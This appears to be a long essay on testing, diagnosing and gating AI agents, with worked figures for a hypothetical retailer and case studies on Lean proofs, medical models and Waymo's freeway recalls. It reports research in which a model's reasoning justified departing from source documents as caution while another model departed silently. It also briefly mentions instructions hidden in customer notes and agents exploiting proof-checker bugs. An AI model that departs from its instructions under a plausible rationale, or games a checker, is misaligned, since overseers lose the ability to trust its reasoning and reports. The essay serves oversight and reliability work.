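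Even reasoning that contains the cause can mislead a reviewer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source documents when a task required it. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning records, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o mostly departed from the source without mentioning it. A reviewer who didn't have the original instruction for comparison could easily mistake Claude's reasoning for responsible caution. Because the two models made the same kind of error in different ways, a check for one pattern in the reasoning could miss the other.

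Asking the agent afterwards doesn't avoid the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same information. This suggests that neither could draw on special knowledge of itself, though larger models might differ. Cursor's confession to Crane may have been accurate, but there is little reason to trust it more than another model's guess.

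Interpretability tools are meant to find the cause of a failure inside the model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds: activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations; natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words; and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into labelled features. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would substantially change another model's behaviour. None of the tools made Claude's predictions more accurate, and the result was the same for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

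The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tool had worked in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk. The quirk stood out because nothing in the prompt accounted for it, whereas the ordinary failures came from something in the prompt.

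This is discouraging, but interpretability may still help. The researchers tested only tools that read the model's activations, not tools that alter them to see what changes. They also asked questions that a simple experiment could answer. Companies need interpretability most where no such experiment exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues see failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for those cases.

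Interpretability has had some successes. In one case, a model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and a natural-language autoencoder pointed to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt but not the answer, which a developer could correct. But when Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, both usually guessed the cause within three attempts.

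*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a medical imaging model built to use concepts that doctors had defined. Doctors could correct the concepts behind a prediction, which significantly improved the model's assessment of arthritis in knee X-rays. The method requires experts to list the right concepts in advance, which would be much harder for an agent that does many kinds of work.

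For now, the company can often fully diagnose faults in the surrounding software. For a fault in the model, it can often find the trigger by experiment if the failure is common enough, but it will usually have to infer the mechanism from the agent's behavior.

### Where to stop asking why

A sceptic could object that what counts as "the cause" of a failure depends partly on where the investigators stopped. Leitner defines a root cause as the point beyond which asking "why" again would no longer be meaningful, and gives the example of a circuit board that shut down during a test. The board drew too much current because a crack had made a capacitor lose its insulation. The capacitor had cracked because its ceramic was weak and somebody had touched it up with a soldering iron. Leitner stops at the manufacturer's poor process and Goddard's vague soldering instructions, but an investigator could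 go on to ask why nobody had inspected the manufacturer, or why the instructions were vague.

People may also disagree about which step caused an agent's failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that such labels are often ambiguous. PocketOS could blame the model, Cursor's makers could blame the credential, and both could blame Railway for deleting the volume immediately. Removing any one of these causes would have saved the database, and each company would have an interest in looking no further than the cause it blamed.

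The objection is right that a failure seldom has a single cause. But the company doesn't need one. It needs to predict when the failure will recur and to prevent it, and investigators can test both. Either better ceramic or more careful soldering might have saved that capacitor. Better ceramic would also protect capacitors that nobody touches up, while careful soldering would also protect other parts. So the company can compare explanations by how many future failures each would let it prevent. (Doctors have a similar dispute about how much explanation a proven treatment needs.)

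A deeper explanation is better only if it predicts more. "The agent fails on the customers table" covers one table, while "the agent fails when two databases share a table name" covers every shared name, including those that arrive with the merger. If the engineers then found that the agent ignores the part of a table's address that identifies the database, they could also expect it to confuse two folders or two email accounts.

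The next answer might be that the model saw too few examples of such addresses in training. This wouldn't help the company, which can reasonably stop investigating because it can't retrain the model, but the supplier can and should continue. Leitner tells investigators to pass a cause outside their authority up to someone who can act on it, and the company should likewise send its findings to the supplier. The company should keep its own block in place until the supplier has fixed the fault and the company has tested the new version on its own cases.

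## Applying the steps to a deployed agent: a worked example

A hypothetical online retailer uses one agent for four tasks. Each month the agent writes 50,000 internal summaries, sends 20,000 emails to customers, pays 20,000 refunds and makes 200 changes to the shop's live production database. Refunds average $30, with a limit of $50. The agent has a 1% error rate on every task. All these figures are illustrative.

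At that rate the agent makes about 900 errors a month, of which 500 are in summaries and only two in the database. Summaries have the most errors, but they are not the task a manager should worry about most.

### Summaries

A wrong summary wastes about ten minutes of somebody's time, so 500 of them waste about 83 hours a month. Writing all 50,000 summaries by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 4,000 hours. The retailer can tolerate the errors as long as nobody treats a summary as the official record, so a person still writes the notes of disciplinary meetings.

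The retailer will accept an error rate of 2%, and ten errors in 1,000 test summaries put the upper bound on the agent's rate at about 1.7%. Many errors could still occur together, for instance if a new version of the model began to leave out prices, so an employee compares 100 summaries a month with the recordings. If the agent leaves something out of 3% of summaries, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of those summaries.

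Some summaries are of phone calls, and a caller could say something that the agent mistakes for an instruction. The caller gains little from this unless the summary affects something else. If the agent used call summaries to decide on refunds, a false note that a manager had approved a refund would be worth $50 to the caller. The retailer keeps the summaries out of the refund process, so a low error rate is enough for them.

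### Emails

Most of the 200 wrong emails a month contain a small mistake, such as an out-of-date delivery time, and the retailer can send a correction. An email that reveals another customer's data is much worse. The retailer will accept at most one of these a month, or one in 20,000 emails. Establishing that the rate is that low takes 60,000 trials without a leak. The retailer has that many old messages to replay, and a program can search each reply for another customer's details.

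This would measure only accidental leaks. Customers can write whatever they like to the agent, which can read every customer's record, so emails fail the test of adversarial pressure. They also fail the test of correlation, because if the agent misread a notice about Christmas deliveries, it could make the same false promise to all 670 or so customers it writes to that day.

### Refunds

At a 1% error rate, the agent wrongly pays about 200 refunds a month, which cost the retailer about $6,000. The retailer will accept losses of up to $9,000 a month, which corresponds to an error rate of 1.5%. The agent made 20 errors in 2,000 test cases, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 1.45%, so it narrowly passes.

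But the agent pays about 667 refunds a day, and a shared fault or an attack that affected every refund for one day could cost about $33,000, more than ordinary errors cost in five months. That figure assumes the usual number of refunds. If nothing limits the number, somebody who submits 10,000 false requests in a day could take $500,000. Customers write the requests and receive the money, so the retailer has to expect attempts at fraud.

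### Database changes

The retailer wants fewer than one change in 10,000 to do serious damage, such as corrupting a table. That would still allow about one such accident every four years. Showing that the agent meets this standard takes about 30,000 trials without serious damage, or 150 months of live work. Replaying past changes in simulation would be quicker, but the retailer has only a few thousand different ones.

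The agent's password also lets it delete any table, so one error could delete the retailer's whole database, and the acceptable rate for that is far lower than one in 10,000. A wrong assumption about one table could make every change to it wrong. An attacker could also hide instructions to the agent in the delivery notes that customers type.

| Task | Most that could go wrong | Can testing establish the required rate? | Can errors happen together? | Can an attacker cause them? | Decision |
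|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Wasted staff time | Yes, with 1,000 tests | Yes, but the loss stays small | Yes, for little gain | Allow |
| Emails | Leaked customer data | For accidents only, with 60,000 tests | Yes, about 670 a day | Yes | Redesign |
| Refunds | About $33,000 on a normal day | For ordinary errors, with 2,000 tests | Yes, about 667 a day | Yes | Redesign |
| Database changes | Loss of the database | No, it would take 150 months | Yes, across a whole table | Yes | Split up the task |

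### Redesign, diagnose or withhold

When a task fails a test, the retailer can redesign the task so that errors do less harm, diagnose and fix the failures, or withhold the task from the agent. The database work needs all three responses because the 200 monthly changes consist of 180 edits to single customer records, 15 merges of duplicate records and five changes to the database's structure.

The retailer redesigns how the agent edits records, replacing its password with a function that can change only one customer's record at a time and saves the old version first. A wrong edit can then spoil only one record, which a clerk can restore in minutes. The agent will still make about two wrong edits a month, but the retailer no longer needs 30,000 clean trials to accept that.

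Merges are harder to repair, because new orders soon accumulate under the joint record. The retailer wants fewer than one wrong merge in 1,000. Testing for that would take 3,000 merges without an error, or almost 17 years at 15 merges a month, so its engineers diagnose the failures instead. They replay 400 old merges and find four errors, all among the eight cases in which two customers share a name and neither record has a date of birth. The errors disappear when the engineers add the dates, and the agent also gets about half of the other shared-name cases wrong once the dates are removed from them.

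The engineers then instruct the agent to compare email addresses and phone numbers whenever the dates are missing. Such cases make up one merge in 50, so the engineers can tolerate failures in up to one in 20 of them. If the agent handles 60 different cases without a failure, that is enough to show that it meets this limit. The engineers can assemble these cases from old records in a day.

The engineers still can't claim an error rate of one in 1,000 for merges as a whole. The agent got the other 392 merges right, but by the rule of three that shows only that its error rate on such merges is below about 0.8%. The engineers have fixed the failure they found, but there may be others. For now, a clerk approves every merge, which takes about an hour a month.

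The retailer withholds the five structural changes from the agent. A single change could destroy a table, each differs from the last, and an engineer can make all five in a day. The agent may draft the commands but has no way to run them.

### What each redesign leaves uncovered

A spending cap on refunds is hard to set because it must leave room for busy periods. In an average hour, the agent pays 28 refunds worth about $830. Suppose the retailer pauses the agent whenever refunds reach $2,000 in an hour. This would stop the flood of 10,000 false requests almost at once. But the cap wouldn't be triggered by a shared fault that turns every ordinary refund into a $50 one, because 28 of those total only $1,400. The $33,000 loss could still happen, so the retailer also needs an alert for a sudden rise in the average refund.

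IMDA's framework describes how the data-privacy company Terminal 3 caps what its payroll agent can transfer. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. The ceiling alone can't stop the agent from paying the wrong people if the total stays within the limit.

For refunds, an independent check catches much of what the cap misses. A short program confirms that the order belongs to the person asking, that the warehouse has received the goods, that nobody has already refunded the order, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. An attacker then needs a genuine order and a returned parcel for every false refund. The program can't check whether the parcel contained the right shoes. A second language model could check photographs of the contents, but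 it might make the same mistakes as the agent.

The retailer protects customer data by narrowing the agent's permissions. The agent can read only the record of the customer it's writing to, and can reply only to the address in that record. IMDA recommends such limits over written instructions, since an agent can ignore an instruction but can't use a tool it doesn't have. The limits don't prevent errors in permitted actions, such as a false promise in a reply. They also depend on the records being right, so an error in another task can defeat them. If the agent has merged two customers' records by mistake, its email to one customer can reveal the other's orders.

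The retailer holds every email for 30 minutes to catch false promises. About 14 are waiting at any time, and a program stops them all if most make the same unusual promise, but a single false promise will still get through. The delay helps only if that program or a person checks the queue.

The retailer also stages its database edits. The agent makes each edit in a copy of the database. A program confirms that only the requested fields of one record have changed, then repeats the edit in the live database. Every night, another program tests a backup by restoring it. But the copy may differ from the live database in some way that matters, and restoring a backup won't bring back a parcel already sent to the wrong address.

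### Approval that becomes automatic

Human approval is practical for 15 merges a month. Reviewing 20,000 refunds at a minute each would take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs, and the reviewers would probably soon start approving refunds without reading them.

IMDA suggests watching how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the agent is good. If 1% of merges are wrong, a careful clerk will find one to reject about every seven months, and a careless clerk will reject none. It would take years to tell them apart by rejection rate. The retailer can find out faster by adding two deliberately wrong merges a month to the clerk's queue. After a year, it will know how many of the 24 the clerk caught.

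Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval, according to IMDA. This helps reviewers, but an agent that has misunderstood a command may also explain it wrongly. The retailer therefore uses an ordinary program to work out from the command which records a merge will combine and what will change, and the approval screen shows the result. If no clerk is available, the merge waits, in line with IMDA's advice to deny actions by default when the approval system fails.

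### Trusting the checker instead of the agent

With a good enough checker, the retailer hardly needs to know how often the agent errs, or why. Let $p$ be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, $a$ the chance that the checker accepts a wrong proposal, and $b$ the chance that it accepts a right one. The share of accepted proposals that are wrong is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Suppose the agent is wrong nine times in ten, and the checker accepts every right proposal and one in a million of the wrong ones. About nine in a million accepted proposals will be wrong. An agent with a 1% error rate and no checker is wrong more than 1,000 times as often.

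The clearest example comes from mathematics. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and asks whether any setting of the switches satisfies them all. With $n$ switches, trying every setting takes up to $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c$ greater than zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

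$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. For large enough $n$, this exponent is smaller than $cn$ whatever $c$ is, so the hypothesis is false.

Language models often write false proofs, and nobody can fully explain why a model writes one line of a proof instead of another. These unexplained errors don't matter here because both labs put their proofs into Lean, a program that checks every step against the rules of logic. Lean applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however many attempts it took.

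Lean can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system took 11 days to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an attempt to check the proof ran out of memory, and that a later one succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

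### What the checker does not cover

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but somebody has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Xena illustrates the problem with a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and states that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ if $n$ is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

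The file may also leave out the main result. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 other theorems in October, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

OpenAI's Lean proof about the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* finds that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. Anthropic warns in its documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", as Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic used its own models to compare the Lean proof with the paper,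 so the comparison could share the errors of the model that wrote them. It also kept the file containing the statement short so people could check it themselves.

A correct Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof that comes with it is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that an AI system can change an argument's meaning when translating it into Lean, and that this happened with an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow. Likewise, even if the retailer checks the agent's command, the agent's explanation of it could still be wrong.

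The checker can be faulty. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a false proof passed both Lean's own checker and an outdated version of an independent one, because each had a different bug. Lean now includes four additional checkers, and its developers have proved one of them consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Some people worried that AI agents would look for such bugs instead of writing real proofs. The developer of the proven checker wrote in December that he had not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

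A correct result may still be useless for a particular purpose. Szeider calculated that the new algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input that could fit in a computer's memory. People can also know that a result is true without understanding it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to help make sense of them.

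The retailer's checks are much weaker than Lean's. Its program can confirm that an edit changed only one customer's address, but not that the edit was for the right customer. The retailer also stops the agent after three rejections and has someone look at what it was trying to do. Otherwise, enough attempts could get a wrong proposal past the checker, just as they can get an attack past a filter.

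### A budget for errors

Software companies already have a way to tolerate some failures without explaining each one. Google's engineers set a target for the share of a service's events that must be good, and treat the rest as an error budget. If the target is 99.9%, the service may fail on one request in 1,000. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an account of how Google runs its services, says that 100% is the wrong target for nearly everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions.

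Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* sets out when failures need an explanation. If one incident uses more than 20% of a four-week error budget, the team must conduct a postmortem, a written review of what happened, with at least one top-priority action to address the root cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must make fixing it a top priority for the next quarter. The postmortems don't assign blame, so that people will report what went wrong.

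The retailer's limit of 1.5% allows the agent 300 wrong refunds a month. Nobody has to explain an isolated error. But if a misread notice causes more than 60 wrong refunds, somebody must find out why and write it up. If more than 180 refunds in a quarter go wrong because the agent accepts late returns, fixing that becomes a priority even if it never happens more than a few times a day.

Google's percentages are a matter of judgement, and a budget that counts errors, like an error rate, ignores how much damage each error does. A deleted database would count as one error, which would use half of one month's budget for database changes if that budget were 1%. A mistaken $50 refund would count the same as a mistaken $5 one. The retailer can measure the refund budget in dollars. For the database, it should write a postmortem after any attempt to delete a table, even if the agent's permissions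 blocked it.

A budget also works only if people act on it. Google's *Implementing SLOs* lists three preconditions: everyone involved must accept the target, the people responsible must agree that they can normally meet it, and the organisation must commit to using the budget in its decisions. The budget has no effect if the retailer's managers raise the limit to 400 whenever the agent makes 350 errors.

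### When to reopen a decision

Google attributes roughly 70% of its outages to changes. The retailer should therefore approve an agent only for the conditions under which it tested the agent.

A new model version is the clearest reason to reopen a decision. The retailer should choose a fixed version if the supplier offers one, so that it doesn't first learn of a change from its customers. It can repeat its tests on the new version and then give it 5% of the refunds. If the new version got all of those wrong for a day, the loss would be about $1,700, compared with $33,000 if it handled every refund. Singapore's Government Technology Agency also introduced coding agents gradually. IMDA reports that the agency began with its own staff and low-risk systems, and did not at first let the agents connect to outside tools.

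An acceptable error rate can become too expensive as volume grows. If refunds double to 40,000 a month, a 1% error rate costs $12,000, which is above the retailer's limit of $9,000. The agent must then get fewer than 0.75% of refunds wrong, and its existing test result doesn't show that it does.

New permissions change the possible loss. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 would raise the worst ordinary day from $33,000 to $333,000 and make an attack worth more effort. New kinds of input matter because the old tests didn't include them. For example, if the retailer starts accepting photographs as proof of damage, its 2,000 test cases don't show whether the agent can recognise a fake photograph.

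A cluster of similar errors is a reason to reopen a decision even if nothing seems to have changed. Suppose a clerk audits 100 refunds a day. At a 1% error rate, five or more errors on the same day would happen by chance only about once every ten months. If they all have the same cause, the retailer should pause that kind of refund and investigate.

IMDA recommends reviewing changes according to their risk, with a full review for a new model and a lighter one for minor changes such as edits to the agent's instructions. But small changes in wording can have large effects, as Karvonen and colleagues found when they renamed two inputs. The retailer should at least repeat its tests after changing the instructions, which takes little work once the tests exist.

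### Common misjudgements

The most basic mistake is to classify the job instead of the action. One sign is a reviewer who approves everything within seconds because most requests are harmless. Another is a log that contains actions nobody listed, such as a table deletion by an agent that was supposed to edit addresses.

People also mistakenly treat copies of an agent as independent. If the retailer runs ten copies of the agent on the same 200 test refunds and sees no errors, it might report 2,000 error-free trials when it has as few as 200 independent ones. The mistake becomes apparent when several copies fail on the same cases or on the same day.

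Testing only on easy cases can make an agent look more accurate than it is. Suppose 90% of refunds are for whole orders, and the agent gets 0.2% of these wrong. The other 10% are for partly returned orders with discounts, and the agent gets 8.2% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 1%, but a test that used only whole orders would measure 0.2%. The retailer would see the difference as soon as it audited a random sample of real refunds.

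The retailer would not see the difference by counting complaints, because a customer who receives $20 too little will probably write in, while one who receives $20 too much probably won't. If nearly all the errors it knows about are in its own favour, it is probably missing most of the errors in customers' favour.

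## High stakes with good averages: medical AI and driverless cars

A model that advises doctors and a driverless car can both cause deaths, which can't be undone, so both fail the test of loss and reversibility. Applied strictly, the procedure would require developers to understand how each of them fails before anyone could use it. But people will still need treatment and transport, and doctors misdiagnose patients and human drivers run people over, often for reasons nobody can establish. If an unexplained machine would kill fewer people than the humans it replaces, requiring an explanation before it is used could lead to more deaths.

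### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that doctors can likewise use an opaque model if careful testing shows that it is accurate at a well-defined task, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain would harm patients.

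London also warns that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. Heart-attack survivors with irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping this would save lives. The drugs did suppress the beats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1991), which compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

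The comparison between drugs and models has limits. Aspirin is the same compound every year, but a supplier can replace a model overnight. Researchers also test drugs in experiments, giving the drug to some patients and withholding it from others. Developers often test a medical model only on old records, which provide weaker evidence and in one case would have been badly misleading.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

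In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home (Caruana et al., *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). Given one patient who died and one who survived, the best neural network ranked the patient who died as higher-risk 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, did so 77% of the time.

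The team rejected the neural network anyway. Another model, trained on the same data, used rules that people could read, and one rule assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals knew of the danger and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

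Testing on past records couldn't expose the fault because the prediction was correct for those records. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care, and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% matches the records perfectly, while a model that predicts 20% looks less accurate. The records show

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, usual care})$$

but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs

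$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, sent home})$$

Another million records of the same kind wouldn't help, because hardly any of those patients went home.

To expose the fault in a trial, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to usual care or to care that followed the model, and then look at the asthma patients separately. If the hospital ran the model during usual care without acting on its predictions, asthma patients would still go to intensive care and the predictions would still look right. The same would happen if doctors overruled any advice that seemed dangerous.

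Suppose each group in such a trial has 1,000 patients, of whom 80 have asthma:

| | Usual care | Care that follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 80 asthma patients | 4 | 16 |
| Deaths among 920 other patients | 92 | 74 |
| Total | 96 | 90 |

These figures are invented, but they show how a model could save lives on average while quadrupling deaths among asthma patients. The gap between 4 and 16 deaths is unlikely to be chance, so anyone who checked would notice it. If each group had only ten asthma patients, there would be about two deaths in one group and one or none in the other, and nobody could tell that difference from chance. Even the larger trial would have exposed the fault only after about 12 avoidable deaths, whereas the team in the 1990s found it by reading a rule.

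### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, over opaque models that come with a separate explanation. If the explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the opaque model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which cases those are.

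Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple models often do about as well as opaque ones when the data consists of meaningful entries such as age and blood pressure. She therefore proposes that nobody use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well.

Caruana and colleagues' later work supports her. Their 2015 model adds up a separate curve for each factor, with a few extra terms for pairs of factors, so a doctor can see how each one affects the prediction. On data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, it was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a standard opaque method. It also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but this time the researchers could see the mistake and correct that part of the model.

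Rudin's rule is harder to apply to the agents that companies now use. A refund check can be a short program that anyone can read, but no interpretable model writes customer emails or software as well as a language model does.

### Reliable at what?

The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*. On their view, a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque model's output if the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody understands how the model works. Evidence of reliability can come from software testing, the model's record of successes and failures, and expert judgement. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2025) extends this view to machine learning in general and includes evidence about how people specify, code, use and maintain an algorithm.

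Durán and Jongsma think doctors still have to deliberate about the right treatment even when a model's output is reliable. A model may correctly predict that surgery would extend a patient's life by a year, but the patient may prefer to spend the remaining time at home.

Reliabilism faces a difficulty because the same model can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another. The pneumonia network reliably predicted who would die under usual care, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous. Seeing the difference required knowing why so few asthma patients had died. The reason lay in the hospital and how its records were produced, and nobody needed to look inside the network to learn it. London's position can accommodate this if "validated" means tested for the decision doctors will use the model to make.

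### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

A hospital could tolerate more mistakes from a model if explanations let doctors spot them. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by asking 457 clinicians to diagnose hypothetical patients with acute respiratory failure. Some AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of a chest X-ray behind the prediction.

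| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The biased models caused an 11-point drop, and the explanations recovered only about two of those points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Other kinds of explanation might do better, since a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not what the model inferred from them.

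Interpretable models don't necessarily help people in the moment either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had members of the public estimate flat prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suggest that the extra information overwhelmed participants.

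Those participants had to judge one case after another, while the pneumonia team had time to study a whole model and knew how hospitals treat asthma. A hospital would probably gain more from having doctors and developers examine a model before anyone uses it than from showing an explanation with every prediction.

### 271 million miles on city streets

Driverless cars have a much longer record of actual use than most medical models. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, it reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have had, or about 180 instead of just over 1,000. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

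Waymo produced this analysis itself. Its crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They counted every crash, whoever was at fault. An earlier version of the analysis, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

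The researchers assumed that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raised the human injury figure to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes that set off an airbag, which they did not adjust for underreporting, also fell by 82%. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or half asleep, so these figures don't show how Waymo's cars compare with a careful, sober driver.

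An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge which minor collisions a person would have reported, and the 68% reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for humans, but that sample covered only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag.

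Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND again applied the rule of three. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human one. Waymo has driven almost that far and says it still lacks the mileage to assess deaths separately.

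The record also combines many versions of the software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current cars. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, and Waymo's cars drove the last ten million of those miles with it, the overall reduction would fall only from 82.1% to 81.5%, a change hardly anyone would notice.

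### Sixteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. Its crash comparison covers only surface streets because the company has not yet driven enough freeway miles, and the IIHS study left out freeways too. The 82% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how safely the cars drive on freeways.

In 2026, several Waymo driverless cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo described the incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction,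 and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

According to the filing, the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car with the first fault might detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid a lorry, while a car with the second would not identify the lane as closed. The form's separate space for the cause is blank. Waymo updated the software to address both faults and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

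On 5 November, three more Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a video of a separate incident, in which a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were trying to hold back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, even after the corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has effectively corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states.

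Waymo then filed two recalls, which it carries out by changing its cars' software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One involved closed freeway lanes, and the other involved cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recalls, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record).

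### Why a good average doesn't excuse the failure

California let Waymo's cars stay on city streets, where the evidence of their safety is strong, but took them off the roads where they kept making a particular mistake. In response to the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video" or isolated incident. That is a fair warning against banning the cars altogether, but California restricted them because of a repeated mistake.

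When one human driver misreads a row of cones, we learn little about the next driver. Waymo's cars share software, so a layout of cones that confuses one can confuse every other car that reaches it, as happened to seven of them in one day. The number of errors also grows with use, since each added car could enter a closed lane. Waymo's recalls covered 3,871 vehicles in June and 4,488 in November.

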